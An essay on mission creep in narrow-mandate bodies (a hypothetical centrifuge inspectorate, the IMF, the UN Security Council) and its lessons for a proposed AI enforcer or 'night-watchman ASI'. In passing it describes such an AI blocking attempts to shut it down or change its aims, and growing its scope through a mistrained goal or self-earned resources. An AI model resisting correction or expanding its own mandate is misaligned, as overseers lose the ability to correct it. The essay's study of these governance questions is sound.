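# Mission Creep in Narrow-Mandate Institutions and What It Implies for an AI-Era Enforcer

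## What a narrow mandate is, and why it matters for enforcers after advanced AI

An enforcer created to do one small job may end up doing a larger one. Founders of institutions have often listed a few tasks in a treaty or statute, granted the powers those tasks need, and expected the new body to do nothing else. Some bodies have kept to their lists. Others were doing things a few decades later that nobody had discussed at the founding, and in some of those cases nobody can point to a vote that approved the larger job. This kind of expansion is usually called mission creep.

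The question matters more now because several proposals for a safe world after advanced AI rely on an enforcer with a deliberately narrow job. The most familiar kind is a treaty agency with human inspectors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the United States and China to ban the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and its *Summary* of a draft agreement describes such an agency, a technical body that would track AI chips and watch large training runs. At the other extreme, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a single artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose task is to keep the peace. Philosophers use "night watchman" for a state that does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The paper's variants come close to a middle option, a treaty agency run largely by AI. In one variant, one system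 guards against biological threats while another blocks unsafe AI. In another, an American and a Chinese system oversee each other.

Supporters have practical reasons for keeping an enforcer's mandate narrow. Rivals find a narrow mandate easier to accept. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on who should run the world, but both might prefer an enforcer that only prevents war to no enforcer at all. A narrow mandate also leaves more for later generations to decide, because an enforcer that only stops invasions and engineered plagues does not settle how people share resources or govern themselves. Because AI is useful, MIRI also chose limits on computing power that leave most household and personal use alone.

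All these reasons weaken if the enforcer's job grows. A government that consented to a body that stops invasions has not consented to one that also rules on its trade disputes. An enforcer is also harder to cut back than most institutions, because it can make others obey. The night-watchman AI would also block attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders agreed on in advance.

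### Mandate, principal, agent, enforcer

A mandate is the task and powers that an institution receives from those entitled to grant them. For example, preventing war is a task, and being allowed to inspect any barracks at a day's notice is a power. An institution can exceed one while staying within the other.

A principal delegates a task and may correct the agent, who carries it out. A treaty agency's principals are its member states, and a national regulator's principal is usually the legislature. Economists and lawyers use these terms whenever one party acts for another that cannot watch it constantly, as when a manager runs a business for its owner. An AI system that acts by itself is called an "AI agent", and it also becomes an agent in this older sense once somebody delegates a task to it.

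An enforcer is a body, human or AI, with the power to make others obey a short list of rules. Many agents lack this power. A weather service, for example, has a mandate and principals, but nobody has to obey it.

### The four dimensions of scope

A mandate's scope has four dimensions: its subject matter, the means it allows, its duration, and the people or territory it covers. Each can change without the others, which is easiest to see in an invented case.

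Suppose ten states sign a treaty to count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. With two weeks' notice, their inspectorate may visit the plants the states have declared, count the centrifuges and publish the number. The treaty lasts fifteen years.

In the fourth year an inspector finds that a plant's centrifuge count is right, but that its warehouse holds enough spare rotors for a second plant. Counting centrifuges while ignoring rotors now looks silly, so the inspectorate expands its subject matter to include rotors and, after a while, the special steel used to make them.

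In the seventh year, a plant manager moves machines out at night before a visit. The inspectorate stops giving two weeks' notice, puts cameras in the halls and begins to seal plants whose numbers do not add up. The ministries, embarrassed by the affair, allow this. The inspectorate's means have grown, and much more has changed than the rotors. At its founding it could only count, but now it can also close plants, which makes it an enforcer.

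The fifteen years then run out during a dispute over one plant. The inspectorate stays on until the dispute is settled, which never quite happens. Meanwhile, inspectors have traced rotors to a machine shop in an eleventh country, which never signed the agreement. They write to the shop, get no answer, and ask the ten governments to stop buying from it until it lets inspectors in. The mandate has now grown in duration and in the people and territory it covers.

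Each of these steps has a decent reason behind it, and somebody who only cared about counting centrifuges properly would probably have taken most of them. If the inspectorate had instead hired three hundred more people to count the same machines in the same plants, it would have grown without changing its scope. John Kirby, a Pentagon spokesman, drew nearly the same line during the American air strikes on Iraq in 2014. The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control* quotes him as saying that mission creep refers to "the mission itself", not to numbers of sorties or troops, or to timelines. Under the four dimensions, though, timelines do count. The ten states agreed to fifteen years, so an inspectorate in its twentieth year is using a power that nobody gave it.

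Whether the inspectorate's growth was mission creep depends on who decided it. Mission creep is growth of an institution's scope beyond its mandate without an open decision by those entitled to change it. If the ten states had met and voted for the cameras and the seals, the inspectorate would have ended up with the same powers, but its growth would not have been mission creep. The definition is harder to apply when ministries see the growth happening and don't stop it.

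### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "mission creep" is much newer than the practice it describes. In December 1992 the United States led a military operation into Somalia. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Pull Out of Somalia* describes the first stage, which formally ended on 26 March 1993, as limited to providing enough security to relieve the famine. On 12 February 1993 the journalist Christopher Burns reported that the mission had "unofficially widened its role" to tasks such as rebuilding houses, digging wells and creating police forces, and that officials called this "mission creep". The widening had therefore begun while the official job was still famine relief.

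The Week credits Burns with the first appearance of the phrase in the English-language press, and Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, has nearly the same sentence as its earliest citation for *mission creep*. Other accounts start with Jim Hoagland's Washington Post column of 15 April 1993, which appeared two months after Burns's report. Burns was probably not the first to use the phrase, though. In Burns's report, officials were already using it, and *The Problem of Mission Creep* (Kvernbekk, Bøe-Hansen and colleagues, 2020) notes that Merriam-Webster dates the term to 1991, the year before the American-led relief operation in Somalia began. Most likely, the phrase was already in official or military talk by the early 1990s and Somalia made it public.

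The phrase "mission creep" caught on quickly. A history from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff records that in September 1993 the head of the US Liaison Office in Mogadishu asked for a wider hunt for a militia leader's lieutenants and a major sweep through the city. General Hoar, the regional commander, disagreed completely. He warned that American troops would have to stay indefinitely, with a "potential for additional mission creep", unless the UN force changed its strategy or got much better at command and control. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Haiti Clashes Raise ‘Mission Creep’ Fear* (1994) applied the phrase to Haiti and explained it as an "unconscious expansion" of the troops' basic role.

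The diplomat Richard Holbrooke, recalling debates inside the Clinton administration, complained that nobody had ever clearly defined "mission creep" and that officials invoked it only to kill someone else's proposal. In a 1998 study, which The Week summarises, Adam Siegel tried to clarify the term by distinguishing four kinds of change. Task accretion is taking on whatever tasks the original objective turns out to need. In a mission shift, forces adopt tasks that expand the mission. In a mission transition, they move gradually towards new objectives that nobody has clearly stated. A mission leap is an explicit choice to change the mission. Under the definition above, a leap of any size is not creep if those entitled to make it do so openly. Whether task accretion counts as creep is arguable, since counting centrifuges properly may require counting rotors.

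### What past institutions can show about an AI enforcer

It is unclear how much the history of military operations, courts and central banks can tell us about an enforcer that does not exist yet and may have no human staff. The growth of past institutions doesn't prove that this one will grow. But we also can't dismiss that history by arguing that institutions grow because the people in them want budgets and promotions, which a well-made AI would not want. A reader's comment under *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* makes a more careful version of this argument, that an AI might carry out its task impartially, without using its surveillance for other purposes. The commenter then partly takes this back, guessing that human methods already allow for impartial enforcement and that it has failed to appear for other reasons.

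A better inference starts from the causes of an institution's growth. The growth is evidence about an AI enforcer only if we can identify a cause that would also act on the enforcer, and then it is evidence only about that one source of pressure. The same institution may have grown for several reasons, only some of which apply to an AI. Its staff's ambitions may have no counterpart in a machine, but a vague word in its founding treaty is just as vague to a machine that has to apply it.

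Kvernbekk and colleagues, two academics and two Norwegian officers, give a small example. A NATO convoy is carrying a medical officer through a war-torn area when a woman approaches with a child who looks lifeless. The doctor, who outranks the convoy's commander and feels a professional obligation to help, insists on stopping. The soldiers form a cordon, the doctor gives the child water, and everyone drives on, relieved. Later they learn that the mother and child were killed for accepting the foreigners' help without the village elder's permission. Kvernbekk and colleagues say that this barely qualifies as mission creep but could be a first step.

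If the trucks carried machines instead of people, the planners would still not have foreseen the woman and child on the road, so that cause would remain in full. The doctor's rank would no longer be a factor. The professional obligation might still apply, depending on whether the developers had trained the system to help people in distress, which they would have had good reasons to do.

The same paper finds that a mission can drift at every link in a chain of command, because each level can misread or garble what the level above it meant. A single AI system might have very few such links, but an agency made up of many AI systems could have as many as an army, or more. Some growth also comes from the top. The coalition in Afghanistan began with an attack on al-Qaida and its Taliban hosts, and by 2008 the participating governments listed an enduring, prosperous democratic state among their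 goals. In the terms above, the principals expanded the mission. Replacing the soldiers with machines would not have prevented this, since governments would still have chosen the goals. Kvernbekk and colleagues call mission creep "too human" to eradicate, and that would be true of growth from the top even if every agent were an AI.

The restraints on mission creep, like its causes, may not carry over to an AI enforcer, though people forget this more easily. Member states can withhold money from an ordinary agency, recall its staff or refuse it entry to a building. If agencies stayed small partly because they needed these things, an AI enforcer that doesn't need them would lack that restraint, even if it also lacked the ambition to grow. The night-watchman proposal, for example, would let the AI earn its own resources in the world economy. An AI enforcer might also grow for reasons that no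 human institution ever had, such as a goal that training got slightly wrong, and we can't learn about those from the historical record.

We also can't learn much from the record about how often narrow mandates grow, because the famous cases are famous for growing, and institutions that keep to their mandates attract less attention. Suppose that ten out of a hundred narrow institutions outgrew their mandates, and that writers covered all ten but only five of the other ninety. Growth would then appear in ten of the fifteen published cases, though the true rate was one in ten. Famous cases can show how growth happens, but they are a poor basis for estimating the odds that an enforcer nobody has built would outgrow its mandate.

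## How to tell mission creep from legitimate adaptation

An institution can expand its scope without doing anything wrong. Centrifuge inspectors who ignored the spare rotors would have failed at their job even though they kept to their mandate. Founders cannot foresee everything, and a mandate that leaves no room for new facts tends to fail when the facts change. A useful test has to separate legitimate expansion from mission creep and help when the people involved disagree about which is happening.

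### Why people say "creep"

Scholars of databases have thought carefully about a similar problem, function creep, which is the use of a data system for purposes other than its original one, as when police start searching a register built to pay benefits. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noticed that hundreds of publications used the term every year but nobody had analysed it. He defines it as a change in what a data system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and people can fairly contest the change later because they didn't notice the difference in kind while it was happening.

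The same change could also go by a friendlier name, such as innovation. Koops notes that "creep" instead suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness. On his account, using the pejorative term makes people see that what looked like more of the same was a change of kind, and calls for the debate that the change needed. Showing that a system has crept establishes only that its defenders owe an explanation, which may turn out to be good.

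Koops's definition fits the centrifuge inspectorate well, because the inspectorate went from counting machines to closing plants in steps that each looked minor. But the definition doesn't cover who was entitled to approve those steps, a question on which international lawyers are more helpful.

### Implied powers and the principle of speciality

In 1948, after several people working for the United Nations had been harmed on duty, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from the government responsible. The UN's founding treaty, the Charter, did not settle the matter. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges inferred the power from the work the UN had to do. They reasoned that the UN must send people to dangerous places, and that those people can work independently only if they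 can rely on the UN for protection rather than on their home governments. The UN could also hardly function if fifty-eight or more foreign ministries had to act together on every claim. The judges concluded that the UN has those powers which the Charter confers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". Lawyers call these implied powers.

The opposing principle is speciality. A state may act on any subject, but an international organisation has only the powers that serve the purposes its member states gave it. This principle became an obstacle for the World Health Organization (WHO) after its assembly asked the same court, in May 1993, whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, given their effects on health and the environment. The assembly made a plausible argument that no health service could do much for the victims of even one nuclear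 weapon, so prevention was the only remedy, and prevention required clarity about whether the weapons were legal.

In the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges voted eleven to three not to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. They held that the WHO could deal with the health effects of a nuclear explosion, but that those effects would be the same whether or not the explosion was lawful. They also said that disarmament belonged to the UN itself, and that the idea of a specialised agency would mean almost nothing if an agency could take up a weapon's legality just by showing that the weapon might affect its objectives. Judge Weeramantry, whose dissent appears in the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), replied that planning and prevention are part of any health authority's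 work, and that a country struck by a nuclear weapon would have to turn to the WHO for help.

The two opinions apply the same rule. In 1996 the judges quoted the 1949 passage on implied powers and found that the WHO's case did not meet it. The UN could not protect its people properly without the power to bring claims, whereas the WHO could treat burns without a ruling on whether nuclear weapons were legal. But the refusal is weaker evidence than it looks that courts will hold agencies to their mandates, because the General Assembly had sent the judges a similar question. As *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ* explains, they could therefore turn the WHO away and still address the substance.

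The WHO's assembly, which consists of member states, had passed its request by the required majority. The judges answered that a vote can follow every rule of procedure and still exceed the organisation's powers. Member states could instead have widened the mandate by amending the WHO's constitution, which they had already amended five times by 1994. So the same governments may be entitled to enlarge a mandate by amending the treaty but not by passing a resolution.

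### How habit becomes law

Adaptation can also be legitimate without an amendment. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of "subsequent practice", meaning what the parties have done under the treaty since they signed it, if this shows that they agree on what it means. Suppose the ten states in the centrifuge treaty watch inspectors seal plants for fifteen years, pay for the seals and never object. A judge would then have good reason to rule that the treaty allows sealing.

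The judges looked for such a practice at the WHO and did not find one. The organisation's earlier reports had dealt with the health effects of nuclear weapons, never with their legality, and one contested resolution could not establish a practice by itself. A practice has to show agreement, and a state's silence is harder to interpret. When the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, debated its conclusions on the subject, one speaker wanted them to require "the awareness and acceptance of the parties", which would stop an organisation from basing a practice on actions its members never noticed.

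Legality is a poor test for mission creep because, through subsequent practice, growth that nobody approved may become lawful if nobody resists it. We therefore learn little about how an institution took on its present activities by finding that they are lawful.

### Four questions

A workable test of any growth in scope is to ask who decided on it, whether it was visible to the principals, whether it serves the original purpose, and whether the principals can still undo it.

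The question of who decided comes from the definition of mission creep, with the correction from the WHO case that a vote counts only if the voters had the power to make that change in that way. Visibility matters because change can be imperceptible, as Koops points out, and principals cannot accept what they don't know about. The question about purpose can be strict or loose. In the strict form, which the judges used in 1949, the original task would fail without the new power. In the loose form, the new subject only has to affect the original task, which is true of almost any subject.

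The last question is about time, because a practice that continues can become law and create jobs that depend on it. *Global Governance Unbound* (2024), a study of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argues that expansion creates staff with new expertise and countries that receive new benefits, and that both groups then resist cuts.

### The IMF and the word "macro-critical"

The IMF is a good test case because informed people disagree about it. It lends to countries in financial trouble and regularly reviews its members' economic policies, a process it calls surveillance. Its legal mandate has not changed since an amendment to its founding treaty in 1978. In 2012 its Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, decided that surveillance would always cover exchange rates, monetary policy, public finances and the financial sector. It would also cover other policies if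 they could "significantly influence present or prospective balance of payments or domestic stability". The IMF calls such policies "macro-critical".

How far the term "macro-critical" reaches depends on who applies it. Between 2018 and 2022 the IMF's Board approved strategies for governance, social spending, digital money, climate change and gender. The climate strategy treated climate adaptation as macro-critical for 60 vulnerable countries, and managing the transition to a low-carbon economy as macro-critical for "almost every IMF member". Liu's *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* quotes an Australian Treasury paper as saying that "the challenge is knowing when to stop".

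**Who decided?** Formally, the Board did, in eight formal and twenty informal meetings on the five strategies. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024) concluded that the wider scope was consistent with the legal framework and that members broadly agreed on the relevance of the new areas. Yet most directors said or implied to the evaluators that the Managing Director and a few powerful members had largely driven the choices. The Managing Director had started the process in all five cases, and many directors found it hard to change course afterwards. Some changes to the proposals came from private consultations that other directors didn't know about. These findings rest on directors' perceptions, but the directors were the ones supposed to decide. In the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024), the Board welcomed the finding that the wider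 scope was legal, and most directors noted the perception that the process had not been fully inclusive.

**Was it visible?** The strategies were public, but the resources they used were much less visible. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF's time-recording system could not show which policy areas staff were working on. Part of the institution had also moved before the directors voted. *Global Governance Unbound* analysed 3,571 staff papers from 2004 to 2018 and found a moderate shift towards subjects such as climate and gender, at the expense of research on the IMF's core topics. The Board did not adopt its climate strategy until 2021. Research papers are not policy, though, and staff have a lot of freedom in choosing what to write about.

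**Does it serve the original purpose?** On the loose reading, the IMF's climate work plainly does. A hurricane can wreck a small country's exports and public finances, and an IMF that ignored this would give that country bad advice. The strict reading is harder to satisfy, and the Board's definition of "macro-critical" doesn't require it. A subject qualifies if it can significantly influence stability, which is uncomfortably close to the argument that failed for the WHO. Advising a government on what storms will do to its budget resembles treating the health effects of a bomb, which the judges allowed, but advising it on how to cut emissions for the sake of the world's climate is closer to asking whether the bomb is legal, which they did not allow.

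New work can also weaken an institution's original work, even when the new work is good and members want it. The IMF's budget stayed almost flat in real terms, so new work competed with old work. Directors and staff told the evaluators in 2024 that the expanding scope was affecting the quality of surveillance. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026) judged the climate advice to be of good quality and said that it had followed members' demand.

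**Can the principals undo it?** As of 2024, the IMF had never declared any of the newer areas to be no longer macro-critical, so the label had only ever added subjects to its work. The pressure to reverse course came from the United States, its largest shareholder. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a US Treasury official, argued that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues", which Liu finds notable because his administration supported international cooperation on climate. Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the next administration's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the IMF of spending "disproportionate time and resources" on climate change, gender and social issues. By the spring meetings of 2026, *Secretary Bessent IMFC-DC Statement* credited the IMF's current review of surveillance with important steps towards reversing the trend.

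So reversal may be possible, and Liu's data on job advertisements suggest that international bodies shrink when their most powerful member loses interest. That is different from the members reversing a decision together. According to the 2026 climate evaluation, the members who wanted to scale back held about a third of quota shares, which measure each country's financial stake in the IMF. The Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) reported that most directors wanted to keep supporting the work.

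### When the answers disagree

The IMF's growth was not mission creep if only the Board's votes count, because the people who could set surveillance policy did so openly. Some of it probably was if we look at what happened before the votes. Koops's idea fits better than either verdict, because each new subject modestly extended the meaning of "macro-critical", but together they changed what the institution does.

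An institution's usual defence, that its mandate has not changed, does not show that its new work is legitimate adaptation. A former senior leader of the IMF told Liu that the mandate was the same and that only its application, and the definition of "macro-critical", kept changing. This is accurate about the treaty, but by the same reasoning the Board could add any subject that somebody could link to economic stability. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's definition of the mandate has a similar weakness. It includes both the treaty's purposes and powers and the Board decisions that put them into operation, so the Board can hardly exceed a mandate that its own decisions help to write.

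Supporters of the expansion have a stronger argument in the IMF's history. Financial-sector policy, now one of the four core subjects, joined the others on an equal footing only in 2007, just before a global banking crisis. Keeping the older list would have stopped the IMF from giving banks the same attention as budgets when it mattered most. The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2024) makes this argument more generally, describing the wider scope as an "agile and adaptive response" to global shocks. Some critics also think the IMF does too little. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the institution, complains that the IMF has integrated climate unevenly into its work.

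Those who see usurpation can accept all of this about banks and still object. Governments joined an organisation with a particular job, and those with small voting shares had little say when the job changed. Subjects such as gender and social spending are close to what voters expect to settle at home. The IMF can also back its advice with loans. *Global Governance Unbound* found that countries which improved on gender equality, or suffered worse climate disasters, had received larger and more frequent IMF loans in recent years. On this view, even an institution that really needs a wider role should ask its members for a new mandate rather than decide for itself.

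I side with the supporters on banks and with the critics on procedure, though procedure matters less at the IMF than it would elsewhere. A government that dislikes a passage on gender in its annual review can usually ignore it, unless it needs a loan. Those subject to an enforcer's decisions can't ignore them. If an enforcer's principals can't undo a change, that should count against the change even when the answers to the other three questions are good, because the principals may have been wrong about those answers.

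## How the UN Security Council's powers grew beyond wars between states

The fifteen members of the UN Security Council are as free to interpret "threat to the peace" as the IMF's Board is to interpret "macro-critical", but they can act on their interpretation by imposing an embargo or authorizing an invasion. The diplomats who wrote the phrase into the UN Charter in 1945 were thinking mainly of one state attacking another. The Council has since applied it, without any change to the wording, to a famine, a coup and an epidemic.

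"Threat to the peace" is an elastic term, meaning a word or phrase in a mandate whose reach depends on whoever applies it. The Council itself applies this term, which is also the main limit on the Council's powers.

### What a finding does

Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. This is the part of the Charter that lets the Council coerce governments. To use it, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then cut trade, transport or diplomatic ties under Article 41, or use armed force under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. Member states have agreed to carry out its decisions, and under Article 103 this duty overrides their other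 treaties.

A finding under Article 39 therefore both removes the protection for a country's internal affairs and lets the Council use its strongest powers. The centrifuge inspectors would be in a similar position if deciding that rotors fell within their mandate also let them seal plants. A finding needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

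The delegates who wrote the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945 deliberately left "aggression" and "threat to the peace" undefined. Bolivia and the Philippines proposed lists of acts that would automatically count as aggression. The committee rejected them because it thought that no list could be complete, that new methods of war would make any list outdated, and that an automatic trigger might force the Council to act too early. The delegates also remembered that members of the League of Nations had each judged for themselves whether a state had broken its promises, with feeble results when Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. They wanted one body that could decide quickly. The case against a fixed definition was even stronger for threats, which concern acts that haven't happened yet.

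Nobody has clear authority to review a finding. Belgium proposed at San Francisco that a state could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion if it thought the Council was infringing its essential rights, but the conference did not adopt the idea. In a 1971 case about South Africa's occupation of Namibia, the court stated that it had no power of judicial review over other UN organs. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) explains that the judges also concluded that the Council could bind member states without relying on Chapter VII, which gave the Council more freedom to act.

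### A few uses before 1990

For forty years the veto kept Chapter VII mostly unused. The Council could act on North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. The invasion was the kind of case the Charter's drafters had in mind, and the Council found a breach of the peace and called on members to help South Korea.

In November 1965 the white minority that ran the British colony of Southern Rhodesia declared independence so that it could stay in power. No army had crossed a border, and Council members argued for months about whether to call the situation a threat to the peace. Security Council Report suggests that some feared the label would lead to mandatory sanctions and then to demands for force. In April 1966 the Council authorised Britain to use force if necessary to stop tankers supplying the colony with oil through Mozambique.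 In December it imposed the UN's first mandatory economic sanctions. How a regime treated the people under it could now count as a threat to the peace, at least in a colony whose legal ruler had asked for help.

The Council was more careful about South Africa, which was a UN member. It imposed a mandatory arms embargo in 1977 because it found that South Africa's acquisition of weapons threatened peace. It condemned apartheid in the same resolution but did not call apartheid itself the threat.

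Between 1946 and the end of 1989 the Council adopted 646 resolutions, about two dozen of them under Chapter VII. Counts vary a little because the early resolutions never named the chapter. Since the 1990s the Council has often adopted that many Chapter VII resolutions in a single year. The comparison exaggerates the growth somewhat, since many of the later resolutions only renew an existing mission, and members sometimes invoke the chapter for effect. Security Council Report cites a 2006 resolution on Sudan that used Chapter VII to make requests of the Secretary-General, a UN official the Council does not need to coerce.

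### Famine, war crimes and a coup, 1991–1994

After the Cold War ended, the permanent members stopped blocking one another for a while. The Council first authorised a coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, an ordinary case of one state invading another. In April 1991 it turned to Iraq's repression of its own people, which was sending refugees across the borders. According to Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803* (2025), diplomats drafted Resolution 688 as a Chapter VII text, but deleted the customary paragraph stating that the Council was "acting under Chapter VII" after learning that China would veto that version. Lawyers have since tended to treat the absence of that paragraph as a signal, which matters for the discussion of Gaza below.

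The Council went further in Resolution 794 of 3 December 1992, when it found unanimously that "the magnitude of the human tragedy" in Somalia was a threat to international peace and security. It based this finding on the suffering and on the fighters obstructing relief, and cited no attack on a neighbouring state. The Council authorised an American-led force to use all necessary means to make relief deliveries safe. Somalia had no functioning government that could consent or object. To reassure members worried about precedent, the drafters wrote that the case had a "unique character" and needed an exceptional response.

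The Council then widened the mandate itself. On 26 March 1993 it gave a UN force that would take over from the Americans the added tasks of disarming the factions and helping to rebuild the country's police and political institutions. The Council had the authority to do this and voted openly, although Burns had reported six weeks earlier that the troops were doing some of that work. In June militia fighters killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and the Council called for the arrest of those responsible. The manhunt led to the battle in Mogadishu that October in which 18 American soldiers died. The Americans left by March 1994 and the UN a year later.

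After that, governments wanted smaller missions. Casualties can evidently lead them to narrow a mandate faster than any legal argument can. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the Council voted to cut its force there to about 270 people, even though Rwanda was where a wider mandate was most needed.

Meanwhile, the Council also adopted new means of enforcement. In May 1993 it passed Resolution 827, which created a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Article 41 mentions trade, railways, radio and diplomatic relations, but not courts. The alternative, a treaty, would have taken years to negotiate, and the governments whose people were committing the crimes could have refused to sign it. The tribunal operated until 2017 and extended the Council's coercion to individuals as well as states.

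In Haiti, the Council extended its powers to a country's form of government. Soldiers had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. In Resolution 940 of July 1994, the Council authorised a multinational force to remove the military leaders and return him to office. Brazil and China abstained, and Uruguay objected that Haiti's internal politics did not threaten international peace. The drafters again wrote that the case was unique.

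### Rules for every state

All of these measures dealt with a particular place. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which applied to every state. It declared any act of international terrorism a threat to the peace and ordered all governments to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. Much of the content came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that had only four parties at the time, so the Council imposed on every state rules that most had not yet accepted. The resolution set no end date and did not define terrorism.

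The lawyer Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers by adopting Resolution 1373. In his view, Chapter VII is meant for responding to specific situations, but the resolution legislates by imposing general obligations with no time limit. The Charter gives nobody a general power to legislate. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, can mostly only make recommendations, and states normally take on new duties by signing treaties. Once the Council can treat an abstract problem as a threat, Article 39 no longer limits it to particular situations.

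Stefan Talmon, another international lawyer, defended Council legislation in 2005, within limits. Article 39 doesn't require a threat to come from a particular place, so it can cover a terrorist network that moves money through forty countries. The measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, so the Council can order states to pass laws too. Every UN member also sent the Council's new committee a report on what it had done to comply, which supports his case.

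Talmon's side has the stronger argument on the wording. The reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because a government that thought the resolution unlawful could have shown it only by defying the Council weeks or months after the attacks. The strict test for implied powers doesn't settle the question, since a treaty might have achieved the same result, but more slowly.

The same dispute returned in 2004 over Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. This time the Council held an open debate first. According to Security Council Report, Brazil and Algeria questioned whether the resolution needed Chapter VII, and the American delegate answered that it did because the requirements were binding, though it was "not about enforcement". India and Pakistan objected to the Council acting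 as a legislature. The Council then adopted the resolution unanimously, with a committee to oversee it for no more than two years. Renewals have since extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

In September 2014 the Council found in Resolution 2177 that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which nobody had caused on purpose, was a threat to international peace and security. More than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution, so it is hard to describe the finding as a power grab by the Council's fifteen members. The Council asked governments to send help and lift travel restrictions, and used none of its coercive powers. When Covid-19 spread in 2020, the members chose weaker wording, that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, so the Ebola finding has not become automatic for epidemics.

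### What the judges limited

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first man tried by the Yugoslavia tribunal, argued that the Council had no power to create the court. The tribunal's appeal judges took the objection seriously, and Just Security's *An Analysis of Resolution 2803 and the International Stabilization Force* cites their 1995 decision for the principle that the Council cannot go beyond its jurisdiction and is not "unbound by law".

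The judges then found for the Council on every point. They held that the measures listed in Article 41 were only examples and that a civil war could be a threat to the peace. They based the second finding on the Council's own practice and UN members' acceptance of it. One of their examples was Somalia, whose situation the Council had called unique less than three years before. The judges were reviewing the Council only to decide whether they could try Tadić, and could not have struck down a resolution for anyone else.

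In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people with alleged links to al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets without showing him any evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's regulation as it applied to him because it violated his rights to be heard and to effective judicial protection. The EU listed him again with a short summary of reasons and lost in court again in 2013, after the UN committee had taken him off its own list. The Security Council had meanwhile created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal.

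The European judges stressed that they were reviewing EU law. The Council's resolution remained fully binding in international law, and the judgment did not limit the Council's freedom to decide what counts as a threat. Kadi could challenge the last step, the freeze itself, because the Council has no bank regulators of its own and must rely on governments, which answer to courts. An enforcer that froze accounts itself would have left the judges with no EU regulation to annul.

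### The veto as a brake

In practice, other governments have restrained the Council more than judges have. In March 2011 it authorised force to protect civilians in Libya but ruled out an occupation. Russia and China abstained. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels killed Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, in October, and Russia and China concluded that their abstentions had helped to overthrow him. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics*, the two countries jointly vetoed three draft resolutions on Syria in 2011 and 2012, and the number of resolutions adopted fell from 66 to 53 between those years. But the same source says the Council was divided on only a few subjects and otherwise worked largely by consensus.

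The decline has since become more general. According to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Council adopted this many resolutions of all kinds, Chapter VII or not:

| Year | Resolutions |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 57 |
| 2022 | 54 |
| 2023 | 50 |
| 2024 | 46 |
| 2025 | 44 |

The 2025 figure is the lowest since 1991, and only 61.4 percent of that year's resolutions received all fifteen votes. Yet the United Nations reports that 2025 also had the fewest vetoes since 2021. Governments probably do not propose drafts they expect to fail.

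The veto has also stopped the Council from expanding into new subjects. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflicts, although twelve members voted for it and 113 states had co-sponsored it. Similar support had been enough on Ebola because no permanent member objected.

The veto can keep existing measures in force as well as block new ones. Resolution 1373 has no end date, so repealing it would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. When a power has an end date, a single permanent member can make it lapse by vetoing its renewal.

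### The Board of Peace

The Council adopted *Resolution 2803* on 17 November 2025 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution endorsed President Trump's plan for ending the war in Gaza, welcomed a new body, the Board of Peace, as a transitional administration for the territory, and authorised an International Stabilization Force to use "all necessary measures", diplomats' usual phrase for force. The authorisations for the Board and the Force end on 31 December 2027 unless the Council extends them.

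The Board, which Trump chairs, is not a UN organ. Southey (2025), in *The Security Council as Architect*, contrasts it with the UN administrations in Kosovo and East Timor, which answered to the Secretary-General and the Council. The Board must send the Council a written report every six months. Its tasks include reconstruction and supervising the civil service, and the list ends with "any such additional tasks as may be necessary". The Council thus put another open-ended term in the mandate of a body it barely supervises.

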